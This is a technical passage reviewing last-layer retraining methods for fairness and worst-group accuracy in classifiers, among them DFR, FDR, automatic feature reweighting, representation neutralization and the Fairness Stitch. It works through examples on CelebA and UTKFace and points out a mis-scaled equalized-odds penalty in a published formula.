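The invented network with a hair feature h and a sex feature s shows why class balance is only a partial repair on CelebA. There are 5.71 times as many non-blond people as blond people, so balancing the classes adds log 5.71 = 1.74 to the log odds of being blond for both sexes. The difference between the sexes stays the same, and so does the weight on s:

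z = 4.08h + 1.37s − 0.77.

The new head changes only the constant, which was previously −2.51. It classifies more people of both sexes as blond, which raises accuracy for blond men from 0.529 to 0.752, compared with 0.923 under group balancing.

### The "free lunch" and its explanation

LaBonte and colleagues also split the original data at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it and refitted the head on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Although both parts had the same shortage of minority examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments rose by up to 17 percentage points compared with class-balanced training on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" because it required no extra data or group labels, and they left the cause open. On MultiNLI the split hurt performance, perhaps because the network needed all the data to learn good features.

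Hill and colleagues first hypothesised that the cause lay in two known effects of training. The first is neural collapse, in which long training draws the features of all examples in a class towards the class average, which the majority group dominates. This happens on training data but not on held-out data. The second is that gradient descent on an unpenalised logistic loss slowly approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions this boundary also has the best worst-group accuracy. A head refitted on features that had not collapsed might therefore be fairer, whatever the balance of the data.

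Neither effect appeared strongly enough. To measure collapse, the researchers divided the variation of features within classes by the variation between class averages. This ratio falls to zero in full collapse, but it stayed well above zero on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The new heads were still far from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

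They then varied the balance directly, setting the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. They used a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT for CivilComments and MultiNLI. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on both sets together, so that retraining did not benefit from extra data.

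Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A head retrained at a given ratio also had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. The average correlation between the two accuracies was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These correlations were computed from few ratios, and one of the CelebA correlations was only 0.35. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence that the ratio plays a causal role, because the researchers set the ratios themselves. The same pattern appeared on the two image datasets with a Swin transformer, a different kind of network.

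Hill and colleagues found the same result on the standard datasets when they left the natural imbalance in both the training and held-out data. The new head either matched the original to within one standard deviation or did worse.

The "free lunch" therefore owed much to a weak comparison. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by upsampling, which damages whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments when training is long. Upsampling does less damage to a linear head on fixed features, so refitting the head recovered accuracy that the original training had lost. On Waterbirds, retraining on validation data helped because the validation set is better balanced. That does not explain why splitting the training set alone also helped. A few of Hill and colleagues' own combinations of balancing methods also beat every one-stage network by at least one standard deviation. The choice of individual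 examples may explain some of the remaining gain.

### When equal groups are not best

More balance generally improves worst-group accuracy, but on MultiNLI that accuracy fell as the ratio in the held-out data approached one to one. Hill and colleagues explain this with a result from *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which an algorithm sets the weights.

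Their method reserves part of the training set, without group labels, for fitting the head. It then adjusts the weight of each reserved example to lower the loss of the worst-off groups in a separate, group-labelled target set. If g_T is the gradient of the target loss, g_i the gradient of the loss on example i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, then raising the weight of example i changes the target loss at the rate

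−g_Tᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

Examples with a negative rate gain weight. The calculation is affordable because H covers only the head.

The learned weights favoured minority groups but did not make the groups equal. On MultiNLI they gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for DFR. The method was also 1.6 points better than DFR on CivilComments, equal on Waterbirds and 1.3 points worse on CelebA. Unequal weights may not fully explain the gain on MultiNLI, because Qiao and colleagues could also use a larger share of the validation data. The smallest group in that validation set has 613 sentence pairs, which limits each balanced sample for DFR to 3,678 pairs. Equal groups are still a sensible starting point, but an engineer with enough group labels can tune the ratio.

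### Automatic feature reweighting

An engineer can also improve group balance without knowing who belongs to which group. Automatic feature reweighting, the method proposed in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, relies on the fact that a biased network makes most of its errors on minority groups. The engineer trains the network on 80% of the training set and records p̂_i, the probability that it gives to the correct label of each example in the other 20%. The weight of example i is then

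μ_i = β_{y_i} exp(−γ p̂_i) / Σ_j β_{y_j} exp(−γ p̂_j),

where β_y is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ controls how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. At γ = 0 the method reduces to balancing by class. A further term in the loss, λ‖w − w₀‖², keeps the new head w close to the original head w₀.

Suppose the held-out set contains 60 blond men and 1,000 blond women. The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 for all the men and for 150 of the women, and 0.9 for the other 850 women. All 1,060 people are blond, so β is the same for everyone and cancels out of the comparison. With γ = 4, a badly predicted person weighs exp(4 × 0.6) = 11.0 times as much as a well-predicted one. The men's share of the weight within the blond class is then

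60 × 11.0 / (60 × 11.0 + 150 × 11.0 + 850) = 0.21,

up from 0.06 at γ = 0. Raising γ further has a limited effect. Even if the 850 well-predicted women had no weight at all, the men's share would be only 60/210, or 0.29, because the formula can't distinguish a badly predicted man from a badly predicted woman.

The same limit appears in the real data. On Waterbirds, where the original group shares ranged from 1% to 73%, a γ of 4.4 gave shares of 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%. On CelebA no value of γ came close to balance, because blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men. A small γ gave blond men too little weight, and a larger one gave so much to blond women that accuracy fell for non-blond people. A neural network trained to find the best weights from the predictions and class labels alone also failed to balance CelebA.

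Automatic feature reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.0% on CelebA, about six points below DFR. When the researchers balanced the same held-out data using true group labels instead, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 86%, so most of the shortfall came from how the method weighted the held-out examples. On the other three datasets, the method came within one to three points of DFR.

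### How many group labels are needed

LaBonte and colleagues found that a quarter of the worst-group examples produced 67% of the total gain, on average across the four datasets. They started from balanced samples and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. For CelebA, the full sample had 92 photographs from each group, while the 25% sample had 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

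When group labels are very scarce, they are more useful for choosing hyperparameters than for fitting the last layer. Automatic feature reweighting needs group labels only to choose its hyperparameters γ and λ, and on Waterbirds about five labelled examples were enough for nearly its full gain. DFR, which fits the last layer to the labelled examples, overfitted the same five and did worse than the original network. On CelebA, DFR overtook automatic feature reweighting as the number of labels grew.

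If the class labels are known, an engineer can also save effort by choosing which examples to annotate. In the CelebA validation set, someone needs to record the sex of only the 3,056 blond people to find the 182 blond men, plus a few hundred of the others to balance the groups, instead of all 19,867.

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use no group labels, even to choose settings. They take equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class and refit the last layer on them. They divide the validation data into subsets based on the original network's predictions, then choose the number of examples that gives the highest accuracy on the worst subset. This gave 85.3% on CelebA and 88.4% on Waterbirds. They do not apply this method to CivilComments or MultiNLI, where the subsets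 hardly differed in their share of minority examples.

Balancing data by one attribute does not protect against bias from another. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images in which both the style and the colour of one part correlated with the label. DFR did much worse when they balanced the data by style alone than when they balanced it by both attributes, and the difference grew as colour correlated more strongly with the label. Similarly, balancing a face dataset by sex may leave a bias linked to skin colour.

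### Worst-group accuracy is not the equalized-odds gap

These experiments measure success by worst-group accuracy, which can improve while the equalized-odds gap gets worse. This could happen if a new head for the invented network from the first section labeled more people of both sexes blond.

| Share correct | Original head | New head |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blond women | 0.900 | 0.970 |
| Blond men | 0.400 | 0.450 |
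| Non-blond women | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Non-blond men | 0.951 | 0.918 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.500 | 0.520 |

Blond men gain five percentage points, but blond women gain seven, so the gap widens.

A high worst-group accuracy limits the equalized-odds gap. If the lowest of the four accuracies is m, the true positive rates of both sexes lie between m and 1, and their false positive rates lie between 0 and 1 − m. The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − m. For DFR on CelebA, an average worst-group accuracy of 88.3% means an average gap of at most 0.117, whereas the original network's 46.9% allowed a gap of up to 0.531.

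## Adding a fairness penalty to last-layer training

Group-balanced data narrow the equalized-odds gap only indirectly, because the loss still measures only classification error. Adding a fairness penalty to the loss makes training aim to reduce both the gap and the error. In FDR, Mao and colleagues change DFR in two ways. They add a fairness objective to the loss for the new head, and they draw the balanced sample from the combined training and validation sets instead of from held-out data alone.

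### The three fairness objectives

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps, so the loss has to respond to small changes in the weights. A count of errors does not, because it changes only when a photograph's predicted probability crosses the threshold. For equalized odds, Mao and colleagues therefore replace the predicted label with p_i, the predicted probability that person i is blond. Two blond men with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labeled correctly, but they add 0.49 and 0.01 to the measured misses.

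With y_i = 1 for blond people and a_i = 1 for men, the objective is to minimise

L_w + α(fpr + fnr),

where

fpr = | Σ p_i(1 − y_i)a_i / Σ a_i − Σ p_i(1 − y_i)(1 − a_i) / Σ (1 − a_i) |

fnr = | Σ (1 − p_i)y_i a_i / Σ a_i − Σ (1 − p_i)y_i(1 − a_i) / Σ (1 − a_i) |.

L_w is a weighted classification loss, and α sets the weight of the penalty for differences between men and women. The fpr term measures the difference in false positives, and the fnr term measures the difference in false negatives.

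For accuracy equality, the penalty is the difference in average classification loss between the sexes:

L_w + α | L_men − L_women |.

Equal losses do not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose a network mislabels 5 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 for each of the 5 mislabelled women and 0.95 for each of the other 95. Its errors on the men are narrower, with a probability of 0.4 for each of the 20 mislabelled men and 0.9 for each of the other 80. The average losses are 0.28 for women and 0.27 for men, so the penalty is close to zero, although the network makes four times as many errors among the men. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that, in practice, equalising losses did not reliably equalise the measures by which they judged a network.

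For max-min fairness, there is no α and no average loss. Training minimises the largest of the four group losses:

min over heads of max(L_blond women, L_blond men, L_non-blond women, L_non-blond men).

This is the idea behind Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, applied only to the head.

### The experiment

Mao and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CelebA and UTKFace and averaged each result over twenty random seeds. They compared FDR with three other ways of fitting a new head and with a whole network trained with the penalty. The table gives weighted accuracy and the equalized-odds gap on the test sets.

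| What they trained | Data | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole network, with penalty | Training set | 0.914 | 0.499 | 0.804 | 0.141 |
| New head | Validation set | 0.913 | 0.327 | 0.793 | 0.152 |
| New head | Balanced sample | 0.908 | 0.207 | 0.797 | 0.104 |
| New head, with penalty | Validation set | 0.901 | 0.153 | 0.793 | 0.140 |
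| New head, with penalty (FDR) | Balanced sample | 0.892 | 0.107 | 0.781 | 0.026 |

FDR has the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy on both datasets. On CelebA, the penalty did little to reduce the gap on new photographs when applied to the whole network. The network fit every training example, so the training gap was 0.000 and the penalty had nothing to correct, but the gap on new photographs was 0.499.

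For each method, Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of training steps and, where it applied, α (from 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10) to maximize accuracy minus gap. This score gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of gap. A different weighting would lead to another α and another result, so each row of the table shows only one possible trade-off between accuracy and gap.

### The price of each step

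On CelebA, balancing the data narrows the gap between groups by 12 points and lowers accuracy by half a point. Adding the penalty narrows the gap by another 10 points and lowers accuracy by a further 1.6 points, about four times as much accuracy lost for each point of gap removed.

If the gap is in the true positive rates, ten points of it correspond to 18 of the 180 blond men in the test set. If weighted accuracy is close to the plain share of correct labels, losing 1.6 points means about 320 extra errors among the 19,962 test photographs. The same calculation for balancing gives 22 blond men and about 100 extra errors.

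The following table also covers the frozen ImageNet features. It gives the change from each step in percentage points, starting from a new head fitted on the validation set.

| Dataset and features | Gap after balancing | Accuracy after balancing | Further change in gap from penalty | Further change in accuracy from penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, trained on the task | −12.0 | −0.5 | −10.0 | −1.6 |
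| UTKFace, trained on the task | −4.8 | +0.4 | −7.8 | −1.6 |
| CelebA, ImageNet | −29.8 | −1.5 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| UTKFace, ImageNet | −5.8 | +0.7 | −9.4 | −2.0 |

Balancing doesn't reduce accuracy on UTKFace and reduces it only a little on CelebA, so there is hardly ever a reason to skip it. The penalty lowers accuracy by between 1.5 and 2 points in every case, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the gap remains after balancing. With ImageNet features on CelebA, balancing had already removed most of the gap, and the penalty removed only five more points.

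The figures for balancing also reflect differences in the number and source of the photographs. On CelebA, the ordinary head was trained on 19,867 validation photographs, while the balanced sample has 6,276, most of them from the training set. DFR works better with held-out photographs, so Mao and colleagues' figure may understate the benefit of balancing.

The effect of each step also depends on the order. On CelebA, applying the penalty first, to the imbalanced validation set, cuts the gap by 17.4 points and lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. Switching to balanced data then cuts the gap by only 4.6 more points and lowers accuracy by another 0.9. On UTKFace, the penalty alone barely changes the gap, and widens it from 0.185 to 0.197 with ImageNet features. A flaw in the formula, described below, may explain why the penalty depends so much on balanced data in UTKFace's case.

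### Results for the other two objectives

| What they trained | CelebA accuracy-equality gap | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UTKFace accuracy-equality gap | UTKFace worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole network, with fairness objective | 0.049 | 0.393 | 0.037 | 0.710 |
| New head, validation set | 0.043 | 0.598 | 0.029 | 0.689 |
| New head, balanced sample | 0.020 | 0.732 | 0.026 | 0.727 |
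| New head, validation set, with fairness objective | 0.009 | 0.717 | 0.028 | 0.726 |
| FDR | 0.003 | 0.803 | 0.011 | 0.745 |

FDR again ranks first in every column. However, the accuracy-equality result on CelebA is weak evidence of how FDR performs on blond men, because they are only 2.3% of the men in the test set.

The worst-group figures are more informative than the equalized-odds gap, which could shrink through levelling down. Compared with balancing alone, FDR with the max-min objective raised worst-group accuracy by 7.1 points on CelebA and 1.8 on UTKFace, and lowered weighted accuracy by about one point on each. Mao and colleagues do not report each group's accuracy under the equalized-odds penalty, so the extent of any levelling down there is unknown.

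Held-out data might have helped more on CelebA than the fairness objective did. DFR reached 88.3% without a fairness objective, though it used a larger network. Mao and colleagues' balanced head fell from 87.2% in training to 73.2% on the test set, while the head fitted on validation photographs fell only from 63.3% to 59.8%. The larger drop is another sign that training photographs are poorly suited to training a new head.

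### The flaw in the printed penalty

For equalized odds, the men's miss rate should be the number of blond men missed, divided by the number of blond men. The printed formula divides by the number of all men instead. If r is the share of a demographic group that is blond, and m the average probability of "not blond" among its blond members, the false-negative part of the penalty is

fnr = | r_men m_men − r_women m_women |.

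In the CelebA validation set, 182 of 8,458 men and 2,874 of 11,409 women are blond, so r is 0.0215 for men and 0.2519 for women. The penalty is zero when

m_men = (0.2519 / 0.0215) m_women = 11.7 m_women.

The false-negative penalty would be zero for a network that missed 50% of the blond men and 4.3% of the blond women, although its true positive rates would differ by 46 points. It would be above zero for a network that missed 10% of each group and so had equal true positive rates.

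Cherepanova and colleagues give the same formula with the same denominators. They attribute the penalty to *FNNC* (2018), which proposed a way to train neural networks under fairness constraints.

The next table shows how the error affects the whole penalty by applying the formula to four possible heads of the invented network with a hair feature and a sex feature. It uses the CelebA validation shares and counts actual errors instead of probabilities. The corrected penalty divides by the number of people who have the label in question.

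| Head | Blond women missed | Blond men missed | Non-blond women labelled blond | Non-blond men labelled blond | Printed penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From standard training | 0.152 | 0.471 | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.350 |
| From balanced data | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.035 | 0 |
| From balanced data, with men's threshold raised to 0.10 | 0.077 | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.041 |
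| Labels nobody blond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0 |

As printed, the penalty for the head with perfectly equal error rates is about 70% of the penalty for the badly biased one. Raising the threshold for men halves the penalty, even though it makes the head less fair. For the head from standard training, the false-negative part of the penalty would even shrink if the head missed more blond men, because the women's term is larger.

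The printed penalty still has some use on CelebA. Non-blond people are 75% of the women and 98% of the men, so its false-positive part is only slightly distorted. In the invented network, standard training mislabels non-blond women about ten times as often as non-blond men. A head can correct this by giving less weight to the sex feature, which also helps blond men. This may be how the penalty alone lowered the CelebA gap from 0.327 to 0.153.

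In UTKFace's validation set, older people are 27% of the women and 44% of the men. The part of the penalty that covers errors on older people is therefore zero when the error rate for older women is 1.62 times that for older men, for example 30% and 18.5%. The part for young people is zero when the error rate for young men is 1.31 times that for young women. Standard training tends to produce errors in these directions, because the model learns that a woman in the data is more likely to be young. The penalty therefore misses much of the bias it should remove, which fits the small drop in the gap, from 0.152 to 0.140. It also fits the α that Mao and colleagues selected for that head, which was 0.5, the lowest value they tried, compared with 2 on balanced UTKFace data.

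The error is harmless on group-balanced data, where half of each demographic group has each label. Every r is then 0.5, so the printed penalty is half the corrected one, and doubling α makes up the difference. FDR's own results therefore do not depend on the error, but the penalty's results on imbalanced data do if the code follows the printed formula. Anyone who reuses Mao and colleagues' released code on imbalanced data should first check which counts it divides by.

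The correction is to divide the men's misses by Σ y_i a_i and their false positives by Σ (1 − y_i)a_i, and the women's errors by the corresponding sums for women. This works best when each training step uses the whole dataset, as Mao and colleagues' did. A random batch of 400 photographs from the CelebA validation set would contain about four blond men, so a miss rate estimated from them would vary greatly from one batch to the next.

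### Tuning on photographs used for fitting

Mao and colleagues say they tuned their settings on a separate validation set. But their balanced CelebA sample includes all 1,569 blond men in the training and validation sets, so they fitted the head on every photograph of a blond man that was available for comparing settings. The same is true of the 2,477 older women in UTKFace. They fitted the two heads that didn't use balanced data on the validation set itself.

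This overlap makes the choice of settings less reliable, although it does not directly inflate the test results, because the test photographs remained separate. A head that has overfitted the blond men will show a small gap on them, so tuning may select too many training steps or the wrong α. For FDR on CelebA, the gap was 0.031 in training and 0.107 on the test set. DFR avoids the problem by splitting the held-out data, which leaves 91 blond men for fitting and 91 for comparing settings.

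### An independent comparison

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) tested FDR and twelve other methods on CelebA. FDR had an equalized-odds difference of 0.127 ± 0.026, close to Mao and colleagues' 0.107. Only one method did better, at 0.047. The study calls it US, apparently short for undersampling, which balances the data by discarding examples. The other eleven ranged from 0.160 to 0.576.

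This supports the claim that FDR narrows the gap, but suggests that balancing can sometimes narrow it further without a fairness penalty. The gap alone is not enough to choose between the methods, because undersampling discards most of the photographs and may reduce accuracy more.

### Stronger constraints and other heads

A penalty discourages a gap but does not limit its size. Raising α until the gap meets a set limit can ruin the classifier, because a head that gives everyone the same score satisfies equalized odds perfectly. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* reports that a ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.500 on one image task when the penalty weights were high enough to meet the fairness constraint. The same network reached 0.904 with a built-in layer that adjusts the scores to meet the constraint. Four other networks showed the same pattern.

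Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, replace probabilities with estimates of the error rates themselves. They reduce the frozen features to two numbers per person and estimate how these are distributed in each of the four groups. From the four distributions they can calculate the true positive and true negative rates that any head would produce. They then choose the head that maximises

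accuracy − λ(|TPR_0 − TPR_1| + |TNR_0 − TNR_1|),

where TPR and TNR are the two rates, 0 and 1 stand for the demographic groups, and λ plays the part of α. Each rate refers only to people with the relevant label, so the denominators are correct even on imbalanced data.

The head has two weights and a separate constant for each demographic group, four parameters in all. The separate constants act as separate thresholds, so this head needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time, which FDR does not. On the CelebA attractiveness task, Chai and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds than DFR and several post-processing methods. They cite FDR but did not compare their method with it, so it is unclear how much their method gains over a penalty on balanced data.

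Another option is to change the features that reach the head. *FairSplit* (2026) trains a small projection on top of frozen features from CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers fitted the projection while predicting whether people in CelebA have high cheekbones, then trained a new linear head on its output to predict age. Without using sensitive labels, the new head improved every fairness measure on all three networks tested and kept at least 95% of the average precision (how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones) of a comparable network without the method. An engineer could therefore collect sensitive labels for one task and reuse the projection for a related one.

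### Representation neutralization

FDR requires the sensitive attribute of everyone in its balanced sample. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that can work with guessed attributes and retrains the head without a penalty on group differences.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and freeze the layers below the head.
2. Pair each person with someone who has the same label but a different sensitive attribute. Let their features be z₁ and z₂, and let the original network's predicted probabilities for them be p₁ and p₂.
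3. Average the features and the probabilities.
4. Train the head c to predict the average probability from the average features, by minimising [c(½z₁ + ½z₂) − (½p₁ + ½p₂)]².
5. Add a smoothing term, which penalises the head if its prediction changes as the mixture moves from an equal one towards 90% of one person and 10% of the other.

In the invented network, a typical blond woman has a hair feature of 1 and a sex feature of 1, and a typical blond man has 1 and −1. Averaging their features gives 1 and 0, which keeps the evidence about hair but removes the evidence about sex. If the original network gave the woman a 0.95 probability of being blond and the man 0.50, the new head learns to predict 0.725 for the averaged features.

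The smoothing term is essential for a linear head in this example because the sex feature is zero in every averaged pair, so step 4 does not change its weight. The feature is nonzero in unequal mixtures, and the smoothing term pushes its weight towards zero. At prediction time, the head receives one person's ordinary features and does not require a sensitive attribute.

Du and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in loss between demographic groups. However, this loss compares the new head's output with the original network's probabilities, not with the true labels. The bound therefore limits the difference between groups in how well the head imitates a biased network, which does not guarantee similar error rates.

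When the sensitive attribute hasn't been recorded, Du and colleagues guess it by training a second network to be even more biased than the first. The second network's loss is (1 − f^q)/q, where f is the probability it gives the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by f^q. At q = 0.6, an example with f = 0.9 keeps 94% of its influence, and one with f = 0.1 keeps 25%. The second network therefore learns more from examples that fit the stereotype than from exceptions.

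They then use the model's confidence to guess who belongs to the favoured demographic group. Among people whose actual outcome is the desired one, they count those with high-confidence predictions as favoured and those with low-confidence predictions as disfavoured. They reverse the rule for people with the undesired outcome. They choose the confidence threshold by its effect on fairness and accuracy in the validation set, so they still need some true demographic attributes to measure fairness.

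Du and colleagues ran tests on three datasets. For Adult, the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For MEPS, it was to predict whether a person makes heavy use of medical care, with race (white or non-white) as the sensitive attribute. For CelebA, it was to recognise wavy hair, not blond hair. In most experiments they retrained a two-layer head, but they also tried retraining only the last layer.

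Their equalized-odds figure is the sum of the signed differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, so opposite differences cancel out. It therefore can't be compared with Mao and colleagues' gap. The results on MEPS were as follows.

| Method on MEPS | Accuracy | Equalized-odds figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original network | 0.862 | −0.210 |
| Neutralization, random attributes | 0.856 | −0.163 |
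| Neutralization, attributes guessed by an ordinary network | 0.842 | −0.128 |
| Neutralization, attributes guessed by the more biased network | 0.839 | −0.099 |
| The same, retraining only the last layer | 0.837 | −0.076 |
| Neutralization after training the whole network with an equalized-odds penalty | 0.834 | −0.049 |

With guessed attributes, the method removed about half of the difference and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Random attributes produced more than 40% of that improvement. Du and colleagues point out that some random pairs do differ in race, so averaging them can still cancel some of the racial difference. The softer targets and the smoothing may also have helped, since they discourage extreme predictions for everyone.

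On Adult, the method reduced the head's reliance on sex. Du and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the direction in the features that predicts being male and the direction the head uses to predict a high income. It fell from 0.272 to 0.075. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 0.814 and the equalized-odds figure −0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

The CelebA results are weaker evidence. Retraining both layers gave an accuracy of 0.668 and an equalized-odds figure of −0.290, and retraining only the last layer gave 0.641 and −0.052. Roughly a third of CelebA's photographs have the wavy-hair label, so a network that never predicted wavy hair would be right about two-thirds of the time. A classifier with accuracy close to that can have nearly equal error rates across groups because it has learned little about hair.

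Neutralization improved the fairness measures by 10% more on average with true attributes than with guessed ones. Training all layers of a network with an equalized-odds penalty did about as well on equalized odds as neutralization with true attributes, but improved demographic parity less. So for equalized odds, the main reason to choose neutralization is a lack of attribute labels. When labels are available, a balanced sample with a correctly scaled penalty is simpler to fit and check.

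## Whether last-layer training is a form of post-processing

FDR narrows the gap between groups by changing only the head. Sulaiman and Roy argue in four steps that the head is the wrong place to intervene.

1. By the end of training, a network's last layers keep very little information about the input.
2. The bias comes from the input, so the last layers contain little of it.
3. Debiasing only the last layer therefore resembles adjusting the network's outputs, which is post-processing.
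4. Earlier layers contain more of the bias, so fairness constraints should act there.

Cherepanova and colleagues found that training the earlier layers under fairness constraints often fails, so Sulaiman and Roy add a new layer just before the head. Their 2024 journal version leaves out the comparison with post-processing and the theory behind it, but Sulaiman's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From Data to Fair Decisions*, restates both.

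### How much late layers know about the input

The first step relies on the information-plane theory of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017). The theory describes each layer T by its mutual information with the input X and with the label Y. Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one quantity that disappear when the other becomes known:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T),

where H stands for uncertainty. According to the theory, layers first gain information about the label and then, in a "compression" phase, lose information about the input. Sulaiman and Roy conclude that I(X; T) is close to zero in the last few layers, while I(Y; T) is ideally between 0.8 and 1 bit.

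The two statements cannot both be true. A layer depends on the label only through the photograph, so I(Y; T) cannot exceed I(X; T). A layer with 0.8 bits of information about the label therefore has at least 0.8 bits about the photograph. The target of 0.8 bits is also impossible on CelebA, because only 15% of the people in its training set are blond, which makes the uncertainty about hair colour only 0.61 bits.

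The theory is disputed, partly because mutual information is hard to measure in a network. A trained network produces the same features for the same photograph, so I(X; T) depends only on which photographs have different features in a given layer. If all 162,770 training photographs have different features in every layer, I(X; T) over that set is log₂ 162,770 ≈ 17.3 bits in each one, however much the features have "compressed". Researchers get smaller values by rounding the features or adding noise, but those values depend on how much they round or add. Sulaiman and Roy relied on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's expectation that the pattern would also appear in larger networks, and did not measure mutual information in their own.

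Even heavy compression would not justify the second step, because encoding sex takes at most one bit. On CelebA, a layer could encode hair label and sex in an average of 1.5 bits per person, and a classifier could then separate all four groups perfectly.

Measurements show that late features retain information about sex. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA with a penalty on the demographic-parity gap. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the features just before the head. When the task was to predict attractiveness, this classifier identified sex with up to 98% accuracy, and its accuracy rose by more than eight points as the penalty grew stronger. They tested 72 pairs of task and sensitive attribute, with 12 penalty strengths for each. A stronger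 penalty made the attribute easier to predict in 71 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62.

The error in the third step is to confuse the head's outputs with its inputs. Post-processing works with the outputs, which are two scores that may well contain little beyond the predicted label, while last-layer retraining works with the 512 features that the head takes as input.

Sulaiman and Roy also warn that fine-tuning only the last layer may do badly on data unlike the training data, and cite Kumar and colleagues (2022). But by their own summary, that study found the opposite. Compared with training only a new linear head, fine-tuning the whole network gave about 2% higher accuracy on data like the training data, but 7% lower accuracy on data unlike it.

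### The Fairness Stitch

Sulaiman and Roy propose the Fairness Stitch, which adapts model stitching to a single network. Researchers use model stitching to compare networks, joining the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another through a trainable layer.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze all its layers, including the head.
3. Insert a linear layer between the features and the head, with random starting weights. It turns the 512 features into 512 new ones.
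4. Train only this layer on group-balanced data, with the same fairness objectives as FDR.

The new layer has 512 × 512 weights and 512 biases, a total of 262,656 parameters, 256 times as many as the head. Sulaiman and Roy trained both methods for 1,000 passes through the same balanced data, with a penalty weight α of 20 on CelebA and 2 on UTKFace. They used the validation set to choose the best version of each method.

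| Dataset and objective | Measure | Original network | FDR | Fairness Stitch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, equalized odds | Gap | 0.586 | 0.110 | 0.081 |
| CelebA, equalized odds | Balanced accuracy | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.874 |
| UTKFace, equalized odds | Gap | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| UTKFace, equalized odds | Balanced accuracy | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.793 |
| CelebA, accuracy equality | Gap | 0.213 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
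| UTKFace, accuracy equality | Gap | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.0096 |
| CelebA, max-min | Worst-group accuracy | 0.183 | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| UTKFace, max-min | Worst-group accuracy | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.744 |

The Fairness Stitch did better than FDR on every fairness measure, and its balanced accuracy was never more than 0.003 lower. But most of the differences are small, and Sulaiman and Roy give no error bars. If the CelebA gap is a difference in true positive rates, the improvement of 0.029 amounts to about five of the 180 blond men in the test set. Random starting weights alone can change a network's bias a great deal. When Savani and colleagues trained networks from ten random seeds on each of three datasets, the bias scores varied about ten times as much as the accuracy.

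FDR's original experiments on UTKFace gave an average gap of 0.026 over twenty seeds, less than half of either figure in the table, though they may have used a different random split of the data.

### Why the stitch is equivalent to a new head

The frozen head computes WΦ(x) + b. If the stitching layer computes SΦ(x) + d, the stitched network's scores are

z = W(SΦ(x) + d) + b = (WS)Φ(x) + (Wd + b).

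WS has two rows of 512 weights, and Wd + b is a pair of constants, so the stitching layer and the head together form an ordinary linear head on the original features. An engineer could multiply the matrices after training, delete the stitching layer and get the same predictions.

The stitch can also reproduce any linear head. Take a head with weights V and constants c, and suppose that W has full row rank, meaning that neither of its two rows is a multiple of the other. Then WWᵀ has an inverse, and the choice

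S = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹V, d = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(c − b)

gives WS = V and Wd + b = c. With two classes, even full row rank is more than necessary. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the stitch can produce every possible classifier as long as the two rows of W are not identical.

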